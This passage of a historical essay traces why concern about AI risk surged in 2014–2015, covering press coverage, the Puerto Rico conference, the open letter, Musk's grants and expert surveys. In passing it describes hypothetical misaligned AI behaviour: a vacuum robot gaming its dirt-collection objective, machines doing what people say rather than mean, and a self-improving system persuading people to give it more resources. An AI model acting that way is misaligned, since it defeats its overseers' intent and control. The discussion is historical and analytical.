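Other press studies are of limited help because six of the most comprehensive ones take their data mainly from The New York Times, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). A single reporter can also strongly influence the results, since the technology journalist Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in one sample from four outlets. The finding that coverage was mostly optimistic is better supported. A study by Garvey and Maskal, cited in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), found the same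 across several news organisations between 1956 and 2018.

### Why coverage rose before the breakthrough

Deep learning does not easily explain the rise in coverage, which began nearly three years before the Toronto team's victory in the ImageNet contest. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear. They mention a revival of neural networks before late 2009, but that was still mostly of interest to specialists. Nobody entered a deep network in the contest in 2010 or 2011, and few newspaper readers had a phone that could understand speech.

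The front-page story about the panel appeared a few months before coverage began to rise. One article probably could not have kept coverage growing for six years, but it may have shown editors that readers were interested. In 2010 the newspaper started a series on AI and robotics called "Smarter Than You Think", which included *Computers Learn to Listen, and Some Talk Back*. A series like this increases the number of articles about AI whether or not the technology has improved that year. John Markoff, who wrote the 2009 story, was still covering AI in October 2013, when he wrote "The Rapid Advance of Artificial Intelligence", which is excerpted in the University of Washington's *NY Times* (2013).

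Ordinary products may also have increased press coverage of AI. In 2009 the panel's chairs had noticed that AI was spreading into everyday use, even though progress on the hard problems disappointed them, and reporters could write about a search engine or a car without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. This would still be an explanation based on AI's capabilities, but it would explain only interest in AI, not concern about its risks. Mostly hopeful coverage grew for more than four years before the wave's funding and organisations appeared.

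### Deep Blue and Watson

Famous advances in AI had not previously led many researchers or donors to take up AI risk. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and one newspaper reported that pundits saw the match as "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". In 2011 another IBM machine, Watson, beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

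The usual reply, that a victory in one game did not suggest general progress, is convincing for Deep Blue. Three years after the match, Joy still thought that computers clearly could not think, and Brown and Duguid wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way. The match was no reason for them to think otherwise, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Selman took the same view of later game-playing systems, and said in 2021 that skills like those of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, were "not yet general AI capabilities".

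Watson is a harder case because it answered questions on almost any subject, phrased in ordinary English, and IBM soon applied it to medical diagnosis. A later New York Times article, quoted in Enlitic's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence Unfolds in Small Steps* (2016), called its win "a stunning achievement that suggested limitless horizons for artificial intelligence". Selman named Watson's engineering team among the reasons for faster progress.

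Watson seems to have impressed journalists more than it changed researchers' expectations. The month Watson won, the New York Post published *The Machine Age* (2011), which explained that a toddler or a dog can tell hundreds of objects apart at a glance and that building a computer vision system to match them had proved very difficult. Itamar Arel's commentary on the panel, published the following year, still treated the breakthrough as something to come.

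This argument risks being circular, because one could call any advance "general" simply because concern followed it. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is also a narrow task, arguably narrower than *Jeopardy!*. A better test is whether other researchers could use the method for something else. By that test the difference is large. Within a year of the Toronto team's win, the vast majority of its competitors had adopted deep networks, and similar networks were already improving speech recognition. Nothing comparable happened with the program that beat Kasparov. This difference explains the concern among researchers, who could see the method spreading, but it does much less to explain the public's alarm.

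### Whether public alarm followed progress

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that people came to associate AI with existential risk after the last quarter of 2014. They attribute this change to public statements by experts rather than to any disaster. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) likewise traced the excitement in the press that December to Bostrom's book and to Musk and Hawking. If the 2012 image-recognition results had alarmed the public directly, the change should have come sooner.

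The alarm also did not depend on what robots could do. Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced fears about AI by May 2015, when *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) contrasted the graceful, malevolent robots of recent films with real ones.

The capability explanation could still hold if progress in AI alarmed the experts, who then alarmed everybody else. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) describes events in that order, with a revival of AI after 2010 followed by warnings from prestigious people, though Galanos doubts that these people knew much about the subject. This account is plausible, but it makes the warnings essential as well as the progress. It also requires that the people who spoke in 2014 were reacting to advances in AI rather than to a book or to one another.

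Better evidence could settle some of this. If the same researchers had been surveyed every few years, we could see whether they expected human-level AI sooner after 2012 and whether Deep Blue or Watson had affected their forecasts. The World Economic Forum's article cites a survey in which leading AI scientists expected such machines this century, but a single survey cannot show whether expectations changed. Letters and e-mails from before the summer of 2014 would be more useful than slides from after it, because they would show which results alarmed people before their concerns had an audience. A case in which ordinary people could judge an advance without an expert to explain it, such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022, would also help.

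## The 2014–2015 wave: events, organisations and money

The public warnings of 2014 began in April, when Stephen Hawking published a short article with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce Good's intelligence explosion. In the extract quoted in Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously*, they imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and complained that humanity was doing little more to prepare for AI than leaving the lights on.

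They also wrote that there was little serious research on the danger outside a few small non-profit institutes, naming Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Hawking was one of its advisers by 2015, so even the first warning of 2014 was partly publicity for the institute.

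Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Musk recommended it in a tweet that called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", which Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes. In October he likened AI to "summoning the demon", according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

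By 2014 there were people whose job was to work on AI risk, and in January 2015 they met many of the leading AI researchers. Without this, 2014 might now look much like 2000, when Bill Joy also frightened many newspaper readers.

### What existed before 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the oldest of the four institutes. Its *Transparency and Financials* includes tax filings going back to 2000, the year of Joy's essay, and notes that it was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013. MIRI's donors included Jaan Tallinn and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's foundation. According to filings collected by ProPublica, MIRI spent about $640,000 in 2010, twice that in 2012, and a little under $1 million in 2014.

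The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million. The institute's small share was enough to pay a few people for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg (2024), one of the first people Bostrom hired, wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He puts the funding from Martin's school at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, and recalls that the staff sometimes had to do less relevant research to pay the bills. In the early years they worked largely on the ethics of enhancing human beings.

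CSER was much newer. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn announced it in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. The Future of Life Institute was newer still and had no paid staff. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists the institute's 2014 spending as $22,410.

| Institute | Started | Money before the wave | Money afterwards |
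|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Spent $0.64 million in 2010 and $0.95 million in 2014 | Spent $1.65 million in 2015; received $5.8 million in donations in 2017 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | £1.3 million from Martin's school in 2006–2012, £1.2 million in 2012–2014 | Largest grant: £13.3 million in 2018 |
| CSER | 2012 | No long-term funding when announced | Shared a £1 million grant with Oxford in 2015 |
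| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Spent $22,410 in 2014 | Spent $1.7 million in 2015, by its tax filing |

These four institutions were closer to a single network than to independent organisations. Tallinn had co-founded two of them and gave money to a third. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had been an administrator at the Oxford institute before he became CSER's first executive director, and Musk was one of CSER's advisers. If Tallinn had taken up another cause, the Puerto Rico conference might not have happened.

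The early money was probably most important for paying for Bostrom's time. In 2009, the year of the AAAI panel, he began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI grew much longer than he had planned. He shared an early draft at a conference in Oxford in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new AI company DeepMind also spoke. The institute then hired two researchers to work on technical AI safety. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* after five years of work, and he had a draft more than a year before the Toronto team's success with image recognition.

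So the book can't have been a response to that success, although the success may have contributed a lot to its popularity. Joy, who never published the book he planned, was helping to run a computer company for most of the time he was writing. Bostrom had a salary, colleagues who read his drafts, and an employer that wanted the book.

The Oxford institute had also started to meet the AI researchers who would later publicly support the cause. Russell gave the keynote at a conference it hosted in September 2013, seven months before he and Hawking published their article. Sandberg doesn't claim that the visit changed Russell's mind, and Russell may have been invited because he was already interested. Either way, by 2014 the institute was in touch with a textbook author whom other AI researchers would listen to.

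### From a meeting to a letter and a research agenda

The Future of Life Institute's first big project was the conference in Puerto Rico, which ran from the evening of 2 January 2015 until lunchtime on 5 January. The programme is in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Horvitz and Selman were on the organising committee, along with Russell, the three founders of DeepMind and the director of research at Google. No journalists attended, and nobody could repeat what a speaker said without permission. Each afternoon the participants had more than two hours free for discussion on the beach.

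The organisers scheduled the session on the intelligence explosion for late on the second day, after sessions on the economy and on how to build human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the discussion that followed. Unlike in 2009, both sides attended, and they had already spent a day and a half on subjects they could agree on more easily.

The Puerto Rico conference was not expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants and puts spending on conferences at 5 percent of $2.9 million, or about $145,000, most of it for Puerto Rico. Tallinn paid for the conference. Joy could probably have found that much in 2000, so a lack of money doesn't explain why he never held such a meeting. He had no colleagues to organise it, and he would have had trouble finding enough AI researchers who shared his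 worry to attend.

The conference also produced a research agenda. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, one of the two technical researchers the Oxford institute had hired, wrote it with input from the participants. The Future of Life Institute based the open letter on it. For computer scientists, the agenda divided the problem of making AI reliable into verification, validity, security and control. Validity means that the requirements a system is verified against are the right ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Security deals with attacks from outside, and control with whether people can still correct a machine after it starts running.

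The agenda then applied some of these headings to machines that might one day outperform people at most intellectual tasks. Verification gets harder if a machine can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a powerful formal system can't straightforwardly establish that another system like itself is reliable. A mathematician can start work on this difficult problem without deciding whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The agenda argued that such research is worthwhile even if the chance of building these machines is small, as long as it isn't negligible, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

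The 2009 panel had asked for research on verification only in general terms. By January 2015 a researcher could read several pages of specific problems and choose one to work on.

By the end of the year the letter had about 8,600 signatures. The total is limited evidence of researchers' support, because the signatories included filmmakers, futurists and students, as the editor of AAAI's magazine noted when it printed the letter. The early signatories are better evidence of it, because they included the presidents of the two main AI societies and the heads of AI research at large companies.

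### Musk's gift and the grants

Musk announced his $10 million gift four days after the letter came out. In a statement carried by Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), the institute's press release that summer, credits the gift to the "widespread agreement" Musk saw in the letter. The letter may not fully explain the gift, because Musk had spoken at the conference a week before the letter appeared, and people usually need more than four days to arrange a gift of that size. But he had been warning about AI for months, and the conference and letter gave him an organisation to fund and some experts to agree with.

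The institute invited applications within weeks and published the research agenda with the invitation. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) reported at the end of March that about 300 applicants had requested about $100 million in total, and that reviewers had invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. About $6 million came from Musk, and Open Philanthropy, then a young grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

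The biggest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) said it would make his institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines. A little under a third of the money on the published list of grants went to researchers at the Oxford institute and MIRI. Most of the rest went to people at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, many of whom had spent their careers on ordinary AI research.

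Five members of the 2009 panel were among the winners. Manuela Veloso received $200,000 to work on AI systems that explain their decisions, research the panel had recommended six years earlier. Thomas Dietterich received the same amount to study how a learning system can detect situations its designers never anticipated. Selman received $24,950. The panel's members had gone back to their other work after 2009, and some of them applied when somebody offered to fund this kind of research.

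This is good evidence for the institutional explanation, though researchers are skilled at describing their existing work in terms that suit a new funder. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of the projects. Several projects, including one on the economy and one on the future of work, had little to do with AI risk in the sense used here. So somewhat less than the $7 million went to preventing a loss of control.

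Open Philanthropy also described problems with the grants programme, which volunteers ran on a tight schedule. Musk's money had to go out in equal amounts over three years, which made it awkward to fund shorter projects. Applicants were unsure what qualified, and finalists learned that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds, which Open Philanthropy thought might be one reason why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. That under-representation is easier to explain if an existing network of people was deciding what to study than if progress in deep learning had made the research seem urgent.

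### OpenAI and what lasted

In December 2015 Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Two of its founders, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Joy had wanted engineers to stop building dangerous machines, but OpenAI's founders responded to a similar fear by trying to build them before others did, or at least to build them better.

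The billion dollars shouldn't be counted as money for work on AI risk. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 OpenAI probably had the equivalent of about one full-time researcher working on safety, and DeepMind between three and four. MIRI, with a far smaller budget, had seven research fellows. OpenAI is evidence that its founders took the subject seriously enough to mention it when they launched a project the size of a company. It contributed little to safety research in its first year, though it greatly increased what AI could do in later years.

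The grants took time to have an effect. AI Impacts assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, because money moves slowly through universities. It attributed most of that year's growth in spending to MIRI and industry. The grants became important in 2016, when smaller technical projects multiplied. The winners had published more than 40 academic papers by the following spring, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), which adds that White House reports on AI had cited the institute's open letters.

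AI Impacts worried in early 2017 that the field might face a "funding cliff" when the first academic grants ended in 2018, but larger donors had begun to arrive by then. Timelines Wiki lists 2017 grants from Open Philanthropy of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, and the Oxford institute received its £13.3 million in 2018. Measured by money and organisations, the concern had clearly lasted longer than the two years that a wave requires.

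### AAAI's standing and the panel's slow legacy

AAAI had advantages in 2009 that the Future of Life Institute lacked: thousands of members, a magazine, an annual conference and enough standing to bring 25 eminent researchers together. Dietterich, who was AAAI's president when he won his grant, told Etopia News (2015) that promoting responsible applications was one of the association's purposes. But AAAI made no grants for this work. Dietterich's grant came from the Future of Life Institute, a group of volunteers in Boston that was barely a year old.

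A professional society is probably a poor place to run such a programme. Its presidents change every two years and its members have many different interests, so a project can easily lapse when the person who started it steps down. The Future of Life Institute had to satisfy only a few founders, who had started it to work on dangers like this one. The panel's unfinished final report fits this account well, though AAAI's leaders may have agreed with the panel that no urgent action was needed.

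Horvitz kept pursuing the subject after the panel. In a 2014 memo, he wrote that many of the panel's questions would be hard to answer in a single setting, and that a university seemed the most stable host for a longer study. He approached colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, and that June the university agreed to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, with a standing committee and a new report every five years. In later slides, he described the study as endowed for as long as Stanford exists.

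The Asilomar meeting led to an endowed institution five years later, but AI risk was not its main focus. Loss of control is one of 18 topics in the memo, alongside privacy, warfare and the slow adoption of useful AI in hospitals. Horvitz expected the harm from such delays to continue to outweigh some people's concerns about AI. He wanted research on loss of control partly because it might reduce public anxiety by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. His position was close to the panel's in 2009.

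Horvitz made his proposal before Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings, so neither can have prompted it. Two separate groups decided within about a year that the future of AI needed a permanent programme of study. Progress in AI could have encouraged both, but the memo doesn't include Horvitz's reason for waiting until 2014.

The panel's two chairs also helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and the letter described its agenda as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the panel. These links allowed the organisers to present a meeting with Musk and Yudkowsky as the next step in something AAAI had begun. Although the panel did not start a wave of concern itself, it may have made the later one easier to start.

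### Whether the organisations were causes or results

MIRI, the Oxford institute and CSER all existed before the warnings of 2014, and without the Oxford institute there would probably have been no *Superintelligence*. This partly answers the objection that people create organisations and give money when they are already concerned about AI, so neither explains the concern.

But the same dates are a problem for the institutional explanation. MIRI and the Oxford institute both existed in 2009, and no wave followed the panel. Together they probably spent no more than $1 million on AI risk in 2010, compared with $1.75 million in 2014. An extra $750,000 or so a year is unlikely to have made the difference by itself. Better explanations are that Bostrom needed five years to finish his book, and that the institutes had few friends among leading AI researchers until about 2013. Writing the book and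 making those friends required staff and time more than large sums of money.

Most of the large sums came later and look like results of the wave. Musk gave his $10 million after the conference. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after Howie Lempel, its programme officer who reviewed the grant applications, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Sandberg says that his institute's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. The prediction that money and staff should already be in place when a warning succeeds is therefore only partly right, because there was a little money but the organisation that ran the conference had no staff.

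Judging by MIRI's accounts, publicity alone doesn't seem to have brought in the money. Its donations fell from $1.33 million in 2013 to $1.24 million in 2014, although celebrities were repeating its main concern that year. They rose to $1.58 million in 2015 and $2.28 million in 2016. One organisation's income is weak evidence, and donors may just have been slow to react. But the pattern is consistent with celebrities drawing attention to the danger in 2014, and the conference and letter then making it respectable to fund work on it.

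The organisations also sustained the concern, which is easier to show than that they started it. The letter called for research, grants funded some of it within months, and the recipients had reasons to keep publishing on the subject after newspaper coverage faded. People who agreed with Joy in 2000 had no similar grants to apply for.

In February 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the director of CSER, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the conference and the letter were happening then mainly because deep learning and other new methods had brought rapid progress on problems that had long been stuck. He had every reason to mention how much CSER and the other institutes had done. He may have been modest, or he may have thought that readers would be more interested in AI than in who had organised a conference. But Selman gave the same explanation, and the two men had come to the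 subject from opposite sides.

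## Who gave the warnings and how they put them, in 2000, 2009 and 2014–2015

Bill Joy had spent his career on computers, while Stephen Hawking worked on black holes and Elon Musk made cars and rockets. The best-known people who warned about AI in 2014 had no more expertise in it than Joy did, so his lack of expertise is a poor explanation of why so little followed his essay.

But they had more support than Joy, who wrote alone. Even Kurzweil, who had first alarmed him, was looking forward to the machines Joy feared. Hawking published his warning with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. It was easier for AI researchers to decide that a physicist had misunderstood their field than that Russell had.

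### Fame, expertise and both together

Fame alone seems to bring a warning attention but little else. In January 2015 Bill Gates wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as The Robot Report noted. He expected machines to do many people's jobs first and to become dangerous a few decades later. Clive Sinclair, the inventor of the Spectrum home computer, told the BBC that machines as clever as people would make it very difficult for us to survive, and that this was "just an inevitability". As a computing pioneer from outside AI, he was the closest equivalent to Joy in 2014. He went further than Hawking or Musk, but his warning is now mostly treated as a minor addition to theirs.

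Expertise is harder to test, because the experts of 2009 mostly gave reassurance. David McAllester, the panel member who thought a runaway machine possible and dangerous, attracted little notice. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, list Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risk earlier. They write that Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, stated the central problem clearly in 1960. Wiener was famous as well as expert, and no wave followed. The computers of 1960 may have been too primitive for his warning to seem urgent, but in that case the messenger explanation is not enough without the capability explanation.

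An explanation based on the combination of fame and expertise fits the three moments. Joy had fame without expertise in AI, the panel had expertise but gave no warning, and the wave of 2014–2015 had Hawking, Musk and Russell. This fit is weak support, since anything that first appeared in 2014 would fit equally well. The explanation also makes the experts sound more alarmed than they were. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He said this in the same week that Gates agreed with Musk, and less than a month after signing the open letter himself. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted his view with Hawking's.

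A donor who looked up Horvitz in 2015 would have found him about as calm as he had been in 2009, but would also have found Russell, Bostrom's book and a list of research projects to pay for. Russell was one of the few people who warned about AI with both an expert's authority and real alarm, and he may have mattered more than all the other eminent signatories for that reason.

### The eight panel members who signed

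At least eight of the 2009 panel's 25 members signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter: Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Bart Selman. More may have signed, because AAAI's magazine printed only the earliest names and thousands of people signed later. This overlap makes it possible to compare the panel and the letter with the people held fixed, which is rare in this history. Russell's name comes first in the magazine's list, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman. Hawking and Musk are well down the list.

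The list of early signatories is a poor guide to who was afraid, and it does not show that a third of the sceptical panel had changed its mind. McAllester, the panel's most worried member, is not on it, perhaps because nobody asked him. Etzioni is on it, but in 2016 he argued in public that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

The letter's wording explains how Etzioni could sign it. It says that AI research is "progressing steadily", that the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It calls for research to that end. Horvitz and Selman had reported in 2009 that panellists saw value in research on verifying what complex systems do, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". A panellist who still agreed with all of that report's research recommendations could have signed the letter without inconsistency.

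The 2009 report called progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the letter mentions "remarkable successes" in speech recognition and image classification. The letter also leaves out the panel's advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The eight signed a text that did not address how likely a catastrophe was, and they signed it alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge. Doing so was a concession, though a smaller one than changing their minds about the danger.

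One of the eight, Dietterich, gave his views on record before the wave, when a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed him in April 2014. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he did not rule out a chain reaction of self-improving machines but saw no evidence that one was likely. One of his reasons was that he thought limits on memory would stop a system's abilities from growing exponentially. He had worked on CALO, a military-funded digital assistant that learned from experience, and it could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. Very few researchers were studying how a machine should forget.

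This is a fairly weak argument, since disks get bigger and a machine clever enough to redesign itself could presumably learn to delete files. Dietterich told GiveWell that AI researchers considered safety a legitimate subject, but that funding agencies preferred to fund work on making systems more capable. He wanted a foundation to support meetings between computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists, and thought research grants would draw academics in. He said the 2009 panel had been interesting but "did not produce many concrete results".

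Within 15 months the Future of Life Institute had held such a meeting and awarded such grants, including one to Dietterich. He could sign the letter and remain a sceptic, because he already wanted roughly what it asked for. He may have changed his mind earlier, between 2009 and 2014, and he is only one of eight. Selman, by contrast, described a real change in his sense of urgency, and said that machine perception had finally begun to work.

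### Dietterich and Horvitz after the letter

Fifteen days after the letter came out, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) responded in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* to the "luminaries" who had called AI a threat to humanity's future. Most of the article is about programming errors, cyberattacks and what they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, in which a machine does what people say instead of what they mean. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 300 miles an hour and run over pedestrians. They saw fears of out-of-control superintelligence as examples of the same problem, and wrote that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact."

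That sentence got the attention. A LessWrong post, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, presented the article as playing down the danger, until a commenter complained that the excerpt stopped in the middle of a paragraph. In the missing part, the two men asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on the risks. Another commenter pointed out that both had signed the letter, and thought they were telling the public not to panic about the Terminator while asking for more money for safety. One of them had co-chaired the 2009 panel and the other had been a member, and their message in the middle of the wave was much the same as the panel's.

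Dietterich and Horvitz's answer to the Sorcerer's Apprentice was a machine that works out what people intend, monitors itself for failures and asks for directions when unsure. The poster also made the good objection that AI systems are notoriously bad at knowing when they have gone wrong, and added that the article did not discuss whether superintelligence would make the problem harder. Russell also thought the danger came from giving a machine the wrong objective. The two sides agreed about the fault, though not about how bad it could get, which helps to explain why both could sign the same letter.

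Dietterich went into more detail in an essay for the website Edge. An intelligence explosion would not happen by accident, argued Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. A system would have to go through four steps again and again:

1. Do experiments on the world, because pure reasoning adds to knowledge in only a few fields.
2. Discover simplifying structures. The cost of solving most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size, unless somebody finds a short cut.
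3. Use those discoveries to design new computers and algorithms.
4. Give the new systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

Dietterich thought only the fourth step was dangerous, and knew of no system that had done it. But he wrote that with enough repetition, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He proposed limiting the resources that a design system can give to its offspring. He knew the objection that a devious machine might talk people into giving it more, and answered that engineers limit the resources of new devices every day. This doesn't meet the point Vinge made in 1993, that a superhuman machine could argue with the people trying to limit it, because the devices engineers usually test can't do that.

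By October the two men's tone had softened. *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a revised version of their January article, omitted the line about science fiction. They called for "deeper study" of how superintelligence might lead to "even temporary losses of control", and for safety practices if the risk turned out to be significant. They still judged the risk very small, and said the prominent people who had raised it were "mostly from outside of computer science".

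There is no sign that a new result in AI led them to take the subject more seriously in print. They may have been responding to criticism of the January article, or choosing their words more carefully for a professional journal than for a blog. Dietterich also won a Future of Life Institute grant that summer, and being paid to study the risk may have made him less likely to call it science fiction.

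### Etzioni's survey of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni made the most public attempt to show that the field had not been persuaded. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title for researchers with a long record of significant work. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, roughly a mind far cleverer than the best people in nearly every field. Its only question was when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied, or 41 percent.

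| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92 percent of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge quotes some of their comments, including "Way, way, way more than 25 years" and a description of Bostrom as "a professional scare monger". In MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni presented the results as evidence that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

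In their reply, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat in his survey. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. They wrote that one could have added up different rows to get the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

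They were right about the question. Etzioni had asked only when the danger would arrive, which is a separate matter from whether it exists. In his response he apologised for quoting a Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not answer this objection.

Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey that Bostrom had used, of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Muehlhauser had described what seems to be the same survey for the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He reported that respondents considered "on balance good" the most likely outcome, with an average probability of 40 percent, and gave existential catastrophe an average of 8 percent. Although 8 percent is a high risk of catastrophe, someone who wanted reassurance could also find it in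 these figures.

The Fellows' answers still help test the messenger explanation. A quarter of those who replied answered "never" more than a year after the letter, so respected colleagues had not persuaded the field that superintelligence was coming. The 2009 panel had agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but the questions differ too much to show that opinion had moved backwards. Fellows are also mostly senior people, who may not speak for the younger researchers working on deep learning. But the money and organisations of 2015 evidently did not depend on agreement among AI's senior researchers.

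### What each appeal asked researchers to do

If Russell's standing did not persuade his colleagues, the letter's modest request may explain why so many of them signed. A second letter from 2015, which called for a ban, is a useful comparison.

| Appeal | Danger | Request | Cost to an AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's essay, 2000 | Extinction through three technologies | Give up the most dangerous research | Possibly a career |
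| Panel's report, 2009 | Mainly crime, liability and other near-term problems | Reassure the public and study those problems | None |
| Open letter, January 2015 | Unspecified "pitfalls" of AI | Research on robust and beneficial AI | None, and soon a chance of a grant |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | A military AI arms race | Ban offensive autonomous weapons | Some military work |

Joy's essay called for researchers to give up some of their research, but neither the panel nor the January letter called for any sacrifice. The panel and the letter differed mainly in whether they put research or reassurance first. That may have helped the letter, but it seems minor compared with the difference in what followed. Researchers who agreed with the 2009 report had no letter to sign and no grants to apply for.

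The weapons letter shows that researchers will sometimes support giving up a technology. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among its signatories, along with 17,190 other people. Barbara Grosz, a member of the 2009 panel who is not among the January letter's early signatories, signed the weapons letter. Its total is more than twice what the January letter had collected by the end of the year, although the January letter asked for much less.

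Thousands of researchers signed the weapons letter, so Joy's remedy did not fail simply because it was a ban. The letter proposed banning a particular product and left nearly all AI research alone, whereas Joy never said which work on intelligent machines should stop. The proposed ban shared some of relinquishment's practical problems. Dietterich had told GiveWell the year before that violations would be hard to detect and that even invasive inspections might not work. Researchers signed anyway, perhaps because few of them built weapons.

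The argument about AI risk had also changed since 2000. Joy had tied his fear to 2030, so critics could answer that it was premature. Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a big breakthrough was near. Muehlhauser told the World Economic Forum's readers that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin early because they thought it would take several decades. Muehlhauser added that a machine might wipe people out without malice, as a side effect of using all available resources for some other goal.

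A researcher who thought superintelligence was 50 years away could accept all of this. According to slides under Russell's name on the Future of Life Institute's website, few AI researchers think superintelligence is imminent, but breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict. The later warnings improved on the earlier ones more in their argument than in their presentation.

Russell also made a comparison with fusion that appealed to engineers. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him as writing that fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field, and that control would become central to AI in the same way. People don't think a physicist who works on containment is against fusion. Unlike Joy, who had asked engineers to choose between their work and their conscience, Russell told them that safety was part of doing the work well.

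Press coverage made the letter sound more frightening than it was. Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, complained that it had set off "harrowing headlines" such as "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". He thought machines would probably never take over the planet. Gizmodo called the letter a letter of warning, in an article by a reporter who had signed it. In 2009, The New York Times had also put an alarming headline on its coverage of the panel, whose scientists were mostly calm. Since both the panel and the letter got alarming headlines, the headlines can't explain why only the letter led to grants and new organisations.

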